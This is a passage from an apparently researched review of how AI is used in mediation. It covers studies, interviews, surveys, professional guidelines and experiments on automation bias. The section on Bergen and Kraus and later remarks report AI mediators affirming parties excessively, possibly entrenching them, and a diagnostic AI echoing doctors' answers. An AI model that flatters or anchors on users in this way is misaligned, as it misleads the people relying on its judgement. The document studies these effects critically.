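If the model would step in after the second and sixth messages and the mediator never steps in, the distance is 14 in a dispute of 10 messages and 34 in a dispute of 20, even though the mediator missed the same two moments in both. If difficult disputes last longer, their mediators will tend to look less like the model whatever they do. The researchers report no adjustment for length.

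A second measure avoids some of this. It compared the mediator's reason for each intervention, such as hostility or deadlock, with the reason the model would have given at the same point, and excluded disputes in which the mediator stayed silent. Closer agreement was again associated with fewer failures (p = 0.013). This is better evidence that the model can identify what a dispute needs, but perceptive novices may have agreed with the model because both were right.

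Onlookers also preferred the model's interventions. In a blind comparison with a novice's attempt, 71 of 106 people thought the model's was more likely to resolve the dispute, but no disputant had received the messages they judged.

### Professional mediators as the comparison

Earlier studies also compared models with amateurs, and McLaughlin summarises two of them in his slides. In *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 50 written disputes and compared its responses with those of human annotators, whose knowledge of law varied. The model's choice of how to intervene was as good as or better than a human's in 62% of cases, and its messages were as good or better in 84%.

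The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described the same year, drafts statements that a group with differing political opinions might all accept. It ranks the drafts by predicting how much each member will like them. In tests with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. But the human mediators were untrained volunteers, and the task was to summarise opinions about public questions, not to settle a dispute in which participants could lose money, a business or a family relationship.

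In March 2026, McLaughlin told the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) that no study had compared AI with a trained, professional mediator on any task. That statement is now partly out of date. Three months later, Bergen and Kraus (2026) published *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, which compared an AI system with professional mediators in pre-mediation, the private conversation that prepares one party before the sides meet. They do not say how many professionals took part or what training they had.

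In the first study, 38 students imagined a dispute with two flatmates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the AI for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a human mediator. The AI system, built on GPT-4o, had several modules. One estimated what the student wanted and felt, another wrote the replies, and a third checked each reply before the student saw it. A fourth wrote a report for whoever would mediate the dispute.

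Students rated their trust in the mediator and their confidence in a good outcome from 1 to 5. Both ratings rose significantly in both groups. Trust rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI mediator and from 3.09 to 3.73 with a human mediator. Only the AI group felt significantly better prepared to stay true to their principles, and only the human group felt significantly more confident about negotiating. Neither group felt significantly better prepared to understand the other side, the part of preparation closest to empathy.

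Bergen and Kraus call the results "broadly comparable", but they tested whether each group improved, not whether the groups differed. With so few people, they could have missed a substantial difference. The groups may also have been smaller than reported. An average of 3.47 cannot come from 20 whole-number ratings, and all the averages published for this study fit 15 people in the AI group and 11 in the human group. The averages for the second study fit its 22 participants.

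The AI estimated students' preferences more accurately than the human mediators did. Its root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight, was 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the humans. This is promising for anyone who wants help finding the interests behind a position, but the result is limited because both kinds of mediator could ask the students what mattered to them, and the students had little reason to hide it. Preferences would be harder to estimate if a party were ashamed or afraid of losing leverage.

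The AI's messages also affirmed what the student had said 36.6% of the time, compared with 18.9% for the professionals, a weakness that matters more in a real dispute. After the conversation, students in the AI group rated the three issues as slightly more important than before (mean change +0.20), while those in the human group rated them as less important (−0.36). Bergen and Kraus read this as a sign that the AI made students more entrenched.

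That reading is plausible, because in Cheng and colleagues' randomised experiments agreeable replies made people less willing to repair a quarrel. But Bergen and Kraus's evidence for it is weak. They do not report whether the difference between groups was statistically significant, and the AI and the professionals differed in many ways besides how often they affirmed. A student may also rate quiet hours as more important after thinking about them properly, and still be willing to compromise.

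For the second study, the researchers told the AI to challenge vague answers, ask how a flatmate might see things and test whether the student's hopes were realistic. They also made the checking module stricter, and it rejected 22.2% of draft replies, up from 2.6%. With 22 new students, affirming messages fell to 16.8%, slightly below the professionals' rate. Because a single kind remark is harmless, the original checker probably missed the problem by assessing replies one at a time.

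The change clearly made the AI less affirming, but Bergen and Kraus do not report whether it also reduced entrenchment. The students' trust in the AI rose by 0.41 points, less than in the first study, and the rise was no longer significant (p = 0.21). If the difference between the studies is real, parties may trust a mediator less for questioning them, even when the questions prepare them better. The difference could also be chance, since the researchers did not randomly assign students to the two versions.

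No one in either study went on to negotiate, so McLaughlin's statement still holds for the joint session, where a mediator has to respond to both sides at once.

### Comparing a model's values with a country's

All the parties in these experiments were in one country or from one university, so the results provide little evidence about how models handle cultural differences. Researchers usually look for cultural bias by giving a model questions from an international values survey and comparing its answers with the average answers in each country.

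In an invented example, a survey asks people to rate from 1 to 10 how important it is for children to be obedient and how acceptable divorce is. A simple measure of the distance between the model and a country is:

Distance = √[(difference on obedience)² + (difference on divorce)²]

| | Obedience | Divorce | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 | 8 | – |
| Country A | 5 | 8 | 1.0 |
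| Country B | 8 | 4 | 5.7 |

The model's answers are much closer to Country A's. Researchers can then ask it to answer as someone from Country B would, a technique called cultural prompting, and see whether its answers move closer to Country B's.

McLaughlin reports that Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the values expressed by several GPT models, released between 2020 and 2024, with those of 107 countries. Without cultural prompting, all the models leaned towards the values of Western, English-speaking countries and were furthest from those of African and Islamic countries. Cultural prompting reduced this bias but did not remove it. Training in another language may not remove it either, since Naous and colleagues found Western bias even in models trained only on Arabic.

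A mediator could reasonably worry about such a bias, because a model that favours frankness may recommend asking the elder sister for a clear yes or no when a direct refusal would be an insult in her family. But surveys of values do not directly test whether a model would make this mistake. A model may give Western answers to questions about divorce and still correctly explain what "we will think about it" usually means in Seoul, as an American mediator might.

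Cultural prompting can also replace a Western assumption with a stereotype. Some people in Country B will rate obedience at 4 and divorce at 8, as the model does. If the mediator tells the model that the sisters come from Country B, the model's advice may improve for a typical family there but get worse for theirs.

### Simulated disputes between cultures

Newer tests have models mediate between characters from different cultures, though the characters are models too. Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, turned real public conflicts into 40 scenarios, from business deals to international disputes. They kept only scenarios that had failed to settle in three trial runs without a mediator. Eight models then mediated each scenario under 15 conditions, and another model scored how far the parties had come to agree. The main measure was how much of the remaining disagreement the mediator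 removed:

Consensus gain = (agreement with mediator − agreement without) ÷ (1 − agreement without)

If the parties reach 0.4 without a mediator and 0.6 with one, the gain is 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or about 33%. The best model averaged 34.4%. The models tested included small versions such as GPT-5.4-mini, and much stronger models now exist, so this result is a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

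Averaged across the models, the gain was 41.3% in buying and selling disputes and 16.6% in disputes within an organisation. The jersey quarrel belongs to the easiest category for these models, so an AI that does well there may do worse when colleagues, or sisters, have a long history. The two models that responded fastest when agreement slipped had the lowest gains of the eight.

Yun and colleagues also gave the characters Korean, American or Chinese identities. The mediators' gains were smaller for characters whose cultures were more distant from American norms. These differences were small compared with those caused by a character's bargaining style, but consistent. The researchers conclude that the models are weaker with East Asian values.

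This is weak evidence about real Koreans. The researchers gave each character a cultural identity by adding to its instructions a description of a country's scores on six cultural dimensions, and all the characters spoke English. A model playing someone from a culture that respects hierarchy may exaggerate that respect, and a mediator that fails with this character may do better with a real person.

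*CC-Mediation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when to step into a disagreement. In its scenarios, based on the World Values Survey, characters from two countries disagree about something on which their countries' values differ. In one, a man from Cyprus and a woman from Singapore argue over what makes a good neighbour. Six older models read such conversations and chose the turn at which a mediator should speak. They were right 11% to 36% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing, and most tended to choose too early a turn.

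The correct answer was the turn at which the researchers had instructed the characters to start disagreeing. After training on similar conversations, three small models identified that turn more than 91% of the time. They may have learned something about conflict, but such a large improvement could also mean that these artificial quarrels start in a recognisable way, which real quarrels may not do.

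Lee and colleagues then measured whether a mediator's message moved a character from treating their own culture as the standard towards accepting the other's. Explicit guidance on how to respond to different attitudes improved this score for all six models, though only slightly for some. But the score depends on what the characters say, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an accepting reply may be meant to save face or avoid conflict. For example, the elder sister's "we will think about it" could count as progress even if she means no.

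### Expert assessments of advice on armed conflicts

Specialists have also judged models' advice on real conflicts. Bussemaker and Freeman (2025) did this in *AI on the Frontline* for the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a non-governmental organisation that works on peace negotiations. With experts on each country, they wrote three requests for advice, from a Jesuit priest in Mexico about to approach a drug cartel, a teacher and activist in Darfur, and a Kurdish moderate in Aleppo.

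Six free chatbots answered each request once. Reviewers at IFIT scored the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, giving up to 10 points for each of ten aspects of good practice. The average total was 26.7 out of 100. The chatbots scored highest for recommending that local people take the lead (5.7 out of 10) and lowest for checking the facts of the conflict (0.2) and the user's identity and goals (0.1) before giving advice. Bussemaker and Freeman also warn that some of the advice could have put users in danger.

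The method partly explains these low scores. The reviewers saw only the first reply, so a chatbot that would have asked useful questions later got no credit for them. The priest had also asked several direct questions and requested a concise answer. However, the chatbots also did poorly outside the two aspects concerned with checking, earning only about a third of the available points on the other eight.

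No human expert answered the same requests, so it is unclear what a good score would be. A peace negotiator limited to one written reply might also have scored below 50, IFIT's pass mark. The scores also reflect the standards of one organisation, and longer answers tended to score higher.

In August 2026, IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* reported a repeat of the test with the same three requests. The average score rose to 37.1, and ChatGPT scored highest with 47.0. Gemini, which had placed first with 37.8, fell to 30.6. Changes in the models may explain these shifts, but with so few answers per chatbot, some could be due to chance.

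Users may be able to improve the advice by giving the chatbot a paragraph, written by IFIT, that tells it to ask about the context and goals, disclose risks and respect local knowledge. Bussemaker and Freeman report that the paragraph had a large effect in preliminary tests. IFIT's *Improving AI Conflict Resolution Capacities* (2025) explains that the paragraph is based on the scoring criteria, so a higher score would show that chatbots can follow the criteria when told to, but not necessarily that their advice is safer.

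A model's advice may also depend on which countries are involved. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026) found country-specific biases in the foreign policy recommendations of every model it tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are now old, but a mediator between two governments would want to know whether a newer model's advice changes when the countries swap roles.

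The failure to ask questions matters most for contextual judgement. The priest may know that the cartel's local leader was once his pupil, but a chatbot that does not ask will give advice without that fact, and he will have to notice the omission. IFIT did not test whether users notice such omissions, because its reviewers scored only the advice, not how people used it.

### The missing experiment

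No one appears to have published an experiment that gives working mediators wrong or culturally unsuitable AI advice and measures whether they follow it. Hale and Gratch replaced the mediator with an AI, and the novices in the earlier jersey study worked without one. Bergen and Kraus built a system that writes a report for the mediator. They recognise that a mediator might rely too much on a report that misrepresents a party's interests, but they did not give the reports to any mediators.

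*LLMediator* (2023) describes a system that drafts a message when a mediator asks for one, which the mediator can then edit or send as it is. This is meant to save time, since checking a draft should be quicker than writing a message. But if people defer to AI to save effort, some mediators may send drafts they have not properly checked.

The experiment would need advice that is clearly wrong, even though the dispute has no single right answer. Actors could play the bakery sisters, and the younger one could tell the mediator in a private meeting that she must have a fixed sum by the spring. The AI would then recommend a sale that pays her only after a year. To test cultural judgement, the AI could advise the mediator to press the elder sister for an immediate answer. Researchers would first confirm with people from her culture that most of them would find this insulting.

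Some mediators would receive the flawed advice, some sound advice, and some would work alone. The last group matters because mediators may make the same mistakes unaided, as the Madrid doctors often did. If 40% of those with the flawed advice proposed the late payment, compared with 20% of those working alone, the advice would account for a difference of 20 percentage points. An experiment would need about 80 mediators in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, far more professionals than any of these studies is known to have used.

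Asking the mediators afterwards what each sister needed and felt would help distinguish inattention from deference. A mediator who proposes the late payment despite remembering the spring deadline listened but still deferred to the AI, while one who proposes it and cannot recall the deadline did not take it in.

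## What mediators report about working with AI

Without experiments on working mediators, the best evidence of how they use AI is their own accounts. These can reveal habits that researchers had not thought to test, but only those that mediators have noticed and are willing to describe.

### Work that formal accounts overlook

Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, interviewed 21 professional mediators for about an hour each. Sixteen worked in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates. They handled workplace, family, business and small-claims disputes, and had between one and 38 years of experience, with an average of 13.6. The researchers found them through public directories, referrals and other participants, so they are not a random sample.

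American mediators usually train for about 40 hours. The interviewees described a lot of work that formal accounts of mediation overlook, such as chasing parties for consent or reading up on soil analysis for a single case. They also have to manage their own emotions. One, whom the researchers call Mae, tries to be "the thermostat, not the thermometer", setting the mood of the room instead of reacting to it.

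Mediators also improvise. Ana, a divorce mediator, sometimes accepts cases with signs of domestic violence, which the standard rules exclude from mediation. She does so when the client knowingly prefers a quick exit to whatever a court might award. This is contextual judgement, although the interviews cannot show whether it served her clients well.

Mediators also miss things when they work without AI. Ivy, a mediator, thought a 30-minute session had gone well until the husband wrote to tell her that his wife was verbally abusive. Any claim that AI makes mediators overlook context has to account for how much they miss without it.

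The interviewees wanted several kinds of help from AI:

| Help wanted | Mediators (out of 21) |
|---|---|
| Support during sessions, without taking over | 16 |
| Live notes and suggested questions | 10 |
| Drafting agreements | 8 |
| Charts of issues and positions | 6 |
| Drafting agendas | 4 |

Sophie, another divorce mediator, feels unable to tell parties that they are overestimating their chances in court, so she would like AI to give them a probability instead. This would let her influence the parties without being responsible for the estimate. Such influence went wrong in one of Lina's cases, where an AI suggested a settlement figure that anchored the negotiation and stalled it. This is a single anecdote, but it comes from a real dispute, whereas many of the requests in the table were for tools the mediators had only imagined.

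### Fictional assistants and the work of supervising them

Garcia Ayala and colleagues then imagined three AI agents (systems that can act with little human input) and considered how each might behave in a case that a mediator had described in an interview. Nobody has tested these agents.

In one real case, Caleb was mediating between Central American and Armenian students at a school and brought in a junior colleague, Jose, who shared the Central American students' background. Jose began using Spanish slang with them and then telling them off, and the Armenian students withdrew. The fictional agent would hold both mediators to a plan they had agreed on beforehand and privately alert them when they strayed from it. The researchers worry that it would treat Jose's slang as a breach of neutrality when he was building rapport. But by Caleb's account, the exchange drove the Armenian students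 away, so an alert might have helped. Even with hindsight, it is hard to tell whether the alert would have been a false alarm.

The other two agents have similar problems. One charts the parties' positions and might present a lawyer's deliberately extreme demand as a reasonable constraint. The other screens for domestic violence and might mistake a calm abuser for the cooperative party and a frightened victim for the unstable one. In each case, the mediator would have to notice the error, decide whether to overrule the agent, and perhaps explain that decision to the parties. Garcia Ayala and colleagues conclude that AI would rearrange mediators' hidden work more than reduce it.

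A little evidence from practice supports this prediction. Several mediators have told Sarah Cole, a mediator and law professor at Ohio State University, that AI makes their preparation take longer because they have long exchanges with a language model. It is unclear whether the extra time is wasted or reflects more careful thought.

### Experienced mediators on summaries, proposals and deskilling

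Sarah Cole's research for the International Academy of Mediators, whose members are mostly very experienced, examines how AI affects mediators. She described her findings so far in an interview with Mediation Magazine, *Sarah Cole on Deskilling, Disclosure, and Completing the Picture*. Claude wrote the first draft of the interview article from a transcript. Cole had about 36 responses to a survey of roughly 200 conference attendees. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply, and she gives no counts for most of the practices she describes.

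Cole found that mediators use AI almost entirely for preparation. Employment mediators in Southern California, who may handle several cases a day, use it to summarise the parties' briefs, and Cole thinks that even this anchors the mediators somewhat. Nobody she spoke with had used it live between caucuses. But the line between preparation and live use is not sharp, because *Artificial Intelligence and Mediation* (Cole, 2026), a set of slides from February, also lists some use during mediations, largely in breaks.

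One mediator has AI write two arbitrator's opinions, one in favour of each side, and in caucus shows each party the opinion that goes against them. Cole reports that parties find it compelling, even though the mediator tells them AI wrote it. They should be cautious, because the AI also wrote an opinion for the other outcome. Reading only the losing opinion may expose a weakness in their case, but it gives them little information about their odds of winning.

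Mediators in commercial and employment cases often recommend settlement terms to both sides, which is called a mediator's proposal. Some mediators give AI the anonymised facts and ask what to propose, either before or after forming their own view. The order matters because a mediator who asks the AI first has no independent figure to compare with its answer. A mediator who had already decided on $200,000 could ask why the AI's figure was $120,000.

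The slides also describe a mock negotiation that a mediator ran several times with AI, using the offers so far and experience of similar cases. The results were within 5% of the eventual outcome. However, a mediator who knows the prediction may steer the parties towards it, which would make it look more accurate than it was. The prediction may also be easy to make late in a negotiation. If the parties have reached $96,000 and $104,000 and settle somewhere in between, a guess of $100,000 will be off by less than 5%.

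Mediators are sharply divided on deskilling. Some told Cole that AI was ruining them, while others loved having something to consult in a job where they have no colleague to ask. One of those who stopped using it said it was "killing the skills that made me a mediator" and was surprised by how quickly this happened. Nobody measured these mediators' unaided skill before and after they used AI. Researchers did make that comparison in colonoscopy, but even there the evidence of deskilling is weak.

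Cole is less worried that a summary might leave out the fact that matters, because mediators never had the complete record. In many cases nobody could read all the pleadings before the session. She is right to compare the summary with what a busy mediator would otherwise have read. But a mediator who has read 100 pages out of 400 knows that 300 remain and may ask the parties what is in them, which may not occur to a mediator who has a tidy summary of all 400.

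### Surveys in Britain and North Carolina

The Centre for Effective Dispute Resolution (CEDR), a British mediation organisation, ran a much larger survey, with 461 responses from civil and commercial mediators in the United Kingdom (CEDR, 2025). It reports that 64% had considered using AI in their practice and 59% had used it. The wording does not make clear whether the 59% is a share of all respondents or only of those who had considered using AI. If it is the latter, only about 38% of all respondents had used it.

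Mediators who used AI did so mostly to summarise documents, transcribe meetings and research basic points of law. A very few asked it for negotiating strategies or settlement proposals, and none reported using it while engaging directly with the parties. Reading the briefing materials takes 3.9 hours in a typical case, and mediators go unpaid for four to five hours of their work. They therefore have a financial reason to read a summary instead of the materials. Some respondents feared that mediators would become lazy and over-reliant on AI.

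The Civil Mediation Council, another British body, ran a survey on AI that closed on 17 July 2026, but it does not appear to have published the results. In the announcement, *Where is AI Heading?*, Burns (2026) described a mediation in which one party was secretly consulting AI. She would settle a point with him, leave the room and return to find him raising it again with prepared answers. He walked away when the sides were very close, then accepted the other side's last offer a few days later. Burns suspects that he left on the AI's advice, but she never saw that advice. Her account suggests that AI can interfere with a mediator's understanding of a party even when the mediator does not use it.

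For *AI and Community Mediation*, Stephens (2025) consulted six leaders of community mediation, four from North Carolina and two from Maryland. Most had barely used AI, so he gave them an article and some videos in March 2024 and asked what they thought. Their answers are predictions by people who know mediation well, and the models they had in mind are now old.

In one of the videos, a mediator used ChatGPT as a sounding board for a real divorce case. Laura Jeffords thought the mediator was seeking validation from it, a reasonable concern given how readily models agree with their users. Jeffords also feared that supposedly objective information from AI would reflect the dominant culture and disadvantage people from Appalachia, for example. Frances Henderson wondered whether parties would feel as committed to options from an AI as to options they had worked out themselves. Tracee Ford worried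 about which skills mediators would give up for convenience, but as a member of several marginalised groups, she also hoped that AI might treat people more compassionately than humans do.

### Why people are poor witnesses to their own deference

If several mediators report asking AI for a proposal before forming their own view, we can safely conclude that some mediators do this. Their reports are weaker evidence of how common the practice is, and weaker still of how it changes their decisions.

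One difficulty is that people who read advice don't notice the questions they would have asked without it. If a summary leaves out a father's long illness and the mediator never brings him up, she may finish the session without realising that anything was missing. Someone who finds an AI's proposal sensible also can't easily tell whether they would have reached the same terms alone. In the experiment on self-reported reliance described earlier, people's answers were a poor guide to how often they followed an AI system. Those people were not mediators, but there is no obvious reason why mediators should be much better at observing themselves.

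Dependence may also grow too slowly to notice. In Mediation Magazine's *Fresh Ideas on AI* (2026), the law student Jon Michael Gaudin discusses a hypothetical construction mediator who asks AI to evaluate the parties' positions, then to suggest strategies, and gradually hands over more of the thinking. He notes that people do not double-check a calculator. The example fits the experience of the mediator who was surprised at how quickly the damage had happened.

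Professional pride could bias the reports in either direction. Mediators are paid for their judgement, so some will be reluctant to admit that they relied on AI. Others dislike AI and may blame it for a decline in their judgement that has another cause, such as age or overwork. The low number of mediators who report deferring to AI is therefore not good evidence that deference is rare.

### The bakery dispute, step by step

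Suppose the mediator in the bakery dispute uses AI at every stage. The elder sister runs the business, and her lawyer submits 30 polished pages. The younger sister, who wants to sell and take half the sale price, writes two pages herself.

The AI's summary is mostly about the accounts and the valuation, and it reduces the younger sister's letter to a demand for a sale. The mediator prepares questions about the price but none about why she needs the money now. Mediators do report using AI for summaries, and Cole reports that these summaries anchor them. The mediation column *AI in Mediation: The Tool Is Not the Process* (Slaw, 2026) warns that a summary may favour the more polished brief, but does not present this as a finding. The mediator's failure to ask why she needs the money is an inference.

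**Agenda.** The mediator asks the AI to turn the summary into an agenda, and it lists the bakery's value, the division of the proceeds and the sale date. The mediator may carefully reorder these items without noticing that all three assume a sale. Four of the 21 interviewees wanted help drafting agendas, but none is known to have reported this problem, so the narrowing at this step is entirely inferred.

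In caucus, the younger sister tells the mediator about her son's treatment and the spring deadline. During a break, the mediator asks the AI what to ask the elder sister but keeps the treatment confidential, so the AI suggests questions about the price. With only a few minutes left, the mediator works through them and never asks whether the business could afford a loan. Ten interviewees wanted suggested questions, but there are few reports of anyone using them live, so this step is also mostly inference. The list could even broaden the mediator's questioning if it includes an open question that a tired mediator would not have thought of.

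At the proposal step, the AI recommends a sale, with £200,000 for each sister. A mediator with no plan of their own might change the split to £210,000 and £190,000 to recognise the elder sister's work, and feel they had used independent judgement without examining the sale itself. This step has the most support from reports, because Cole describes mediators who ask AI first and Lina saw an AI's figure anchor a negotiation. The reports do not show that mediators stop considering other kinds of deal, so that part is again an inference.

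McLaughlin asks whether a mediator who presents an AI's settlement structure without material changes is still only preparing or has let the AI intervene. The sisters probably wouldn't notice the difference, since the proposal carries the mediator's authority either way.

Each step also builds on the last, so a fact left out of the summary will be missing from the agenda and from any proposal based on it, unless someone puts it back. In this dispute, the caucus is the best opportunity to do that, but only if the mediator is willing to change the plan in response to what the younger sister says there.

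### How professional guidance responds

In June 2025, the International Bar Association published the first guidelines devoted to AI in mediation, the voluntary *Guidelines on the use of generative AI in mediation* (2025). Their three parts suggest uses, identify risks and ways to manage them, and provide a sample statement for disclosing the use of AI. The column in Slaw builds on them by grading particular uses. It rates role-play as low risk, summaries of anonymised documents as moderate, and settlement ranges and mediators' proposals as high. For proposals, it recommends that mediators use AI only in private preparation and never present the result as neutral or authoritative. That protects the parties from giving the AI too much authority, but the mediator can still be anchored by its output while preparing.

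The Singapore Mediation Centre's *Prompt Engineering for Mediators*, a 2026 guide produced with Microsoft, gives the most detailed advice. It lists what AI can help with at each stage of a mediation and what it must not replace. AI must not replace the mediator's preparation and judgement before the session, or their reading of the room and decisions about whether to intervene during it. The Centre also warns that habitually relying on AI can weaken a mediator's reasoning, and that AI cannot take account of what a party has told the mediator in private if the mediator withholds it. The Centre says mediators may use AI for general background on a culture, but should check that background against the individuals in front of them.

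Some of the guide's sample prompts could reduce the narrowing in the bakery dispute. One tells the AI to list missing information as questions instead of filling the gaps, which might have prompted the mediator to ask why the younger sister wanted the money now. Another asks for at least ten settlement options, including non-monetary ones, and a loan might be among them. But Cole saw a colleague generate 30 options for one case and thought them useless because nobody could take them in. The guide does not specify whether mediators should form their own view before they see the AI's.

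In Britain, the first principle of the Family Mediation Council's *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* (2026) is that mediators should not let AI erode their skills, and it tells them to check outputs manually. Manual checks will catch a wrong date more easily than a missing question. The Civil Mediation Council's *CJC AI Consultation Response* (2026) briefly discusses tools that predict the outcome of a dispute. It says anyone who cites such a prediction in a mediation should declare that it came from AI, so that the mediator and the other party can question it properly.

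A mediation centre can also build limits into the tool. The Singapore International Mediation Centre (SIMC), a separate body, launched its Mediation AI Assistant, MAIA, in August 2024. According to SIMC's *Singapore International Mediation Centre celebrates a decade of growth, unveils AI-powered tool* (2024), MAIA summarises the parties' documents, sets out a chronology, compares their positions and drafts an initial settlement agreement for their lawyers to revise. McLaughlin describes it as a case-preparation tool that does not intervene in sessions or assess emotions.

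In practice, the restriction is looser than that description suggests. Chuan (2025), the centre's chief executive, also lists the parties' possible interests among MAIA's outputs in *Use of data, technology, and artificial intelligence tools for enhanced accountability*, and offers mediators real-time support through MAIA. One mediator praised MAIA's answer to specific questions during a mediation. When MAIA suggests what a party really needs, even before the mediation starts, it does a large part of the mediator's job.

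During the pilot, the centre's staff checked every annotation in MAIA's output and found all of them accurate. This is reassuring about what the summaries contain, but the check would not reveal important facts they left out. Feedback from 16 mediations was mostly favourable, though one mediator found the suggested options formulaic. Another called MAIA useful "only after first reading all the materials". Reading everything first would give the mediator an independent view to compare with the summary, but would also take up most of the time the summary was meant to save.

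## Remedies that have been tried and the law on human oversight

Researchers have tested having people form their own view of a case before seeing the machine's advice. The mediator who found MAIA useful only after reading all the materials had arrived at the same remedy. Someone who has already thought about a case may notice when the advice does not fit it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

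A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think at the moment of decision, such as a delay or a requirement to answer before seeing advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such features, and much of the later work on AI advice builds on it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. In the forcing designs, participants either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

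| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing cut the rate at which people followed the AI's wrong choice from 64% to 48%, but people with no AI still did far better on the meals where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, so people must have become less accurate on the meals where the AI was right, which were three times as common. The figures in the table imply a fall from about 72% to 67%. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting.

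*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a newer test that comes closer to contextual judgement. Yan gave 240 trainee teachers in China a set of classroom scenarios. One described a student who rarely spoke in front of the class but took notes, finished the work and participated in other ways. The misleading AI advice treated the student's silence as a lack of engagement and recommended calling on students at random. Participants chose a plan and a reason for it. Such cases have no provably correct answer, so Yan scored participants against the answer that a panel of seven experts considered most defensible.

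When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first gave the experts' answer 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. Those who judged first did about as well as a third group that had no AI. When the advice was good, the two AI groups scored 65.2% and 66.2%.

Judging first gains 16.2 percentage points on misleading advice and loses 1.0 on good advice, so it helps overall if more than about 6% of the advice is misleading. But the loss is uncertain, and its confidence interval includes a loss of around ten points, which would raise the threshold to around 40%. Half of the advice in the experiment was misleading, which makes the remedy look better than it would where misleading advice is less common.

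A trial in which the AI gave better advice had a different result. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a system built on GPT-4, which gave its opinion either before or after theirs. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored 87% on average and the researchers had planted no errors in its advice, so being swayed by it usually helped.

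The trial also revealed a problem with showing a chatbot your own answer when asking for a second opinion, as many people would. When doctors judged first, they pasted their answers into the system, which was supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, the AI's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Everett and colleagues interpret this as the AI anchoring on the doctor. They looked for the effect only after the trial, but the difference is large. An opinion that echoes the doctor's is little use as a check, and the obvious fix is for doctors to write down their view but not show it to the AI until it has answered.

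Cognitive forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some researchers have found that forcing makes automation bias worse. The extra time seems a smaller objection, since Everett's doctors spent only about a minute longer on each case when they went first, a difference that was not statistically significant.

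### Warnings about particular cases

Making their own judgement before seeing the advice gives people something to compare it with, but doesn't show them which advice to doubt. After the trial in Pakistan in which flawed ChatGPT recommendations lowered trained doctors' scores, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested a warning meant to show doctors which recommendations to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group of doctors also saw a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating and a coloured light.

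Under the trial's registered plan, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the light and the accuracy statement together help with errors of this kind, though the trial cannot separate their effects. The score also covers all six cases, so it does not show how much of the gain came from catching errors rather than from making better use of sound advice.

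However, the light is also machine advice. Under the registered plan, one of the three models behind it also gave the recommendations. The other two came from different companies, but models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes. Models can probably spot errors that researchers insert on purpose more easily than errors the models would have made themselves.

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong recommendations, and a doctor with no warning light catches 50 of them. With the light, 40 of the errors show red, and she catches 36 of those. The other 60 show green because the rating models make the same mistake. The green light reassures her, and she catches only 12. She now catches 48 in total, slightly fewer than before, and her new mistakes are omission errors.

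### General warnings

A general reminder that AI makes mistakes takes almost no effort to give. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether such a reminder could stop people from adopting an AI's bias and repeating it later when they work alone.

In their first experiment, 175 students classified tissue images for an invented disease by whether dark or light cells were more common. Beforehand, some read that 20% of a simulated AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. The AI gave the wrong answer for every sample with 40% dark cells and the right answer for all the others, much like a model that consistently misjudges one kind of applicant. After 60 samples, the students continued without the AI.

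Later in the AI stage, students who had read the "20% wrong" message made fewer errors on the affected samples than students who had read no message. But the "20% wrong" group did not differ significantly from students who had read "80% correct", so this experiment gives little support to the researchers' advice to stress errors instead of accuracy. Once the AI was gone, the three groups no longer differed.

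The students who had read nothing about accuracy estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true figure of 17% than either of the other groups' estimates. Yet they followed the AI's wrong advice more often than the other groups did. They seem to have known roughly how often the AI was wrong without recognising which advice was wrong.

A general warning was more effective in the later experiments. In the second, it reduced the bias that remained after people stopped using the AI. In the third, it helped somewhat, but people who had worked with the AI still made more errors than people who had never had it. A warning is therefore worth giving, but it is a poor substitute for correcting the model.

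### Explanations that people can check

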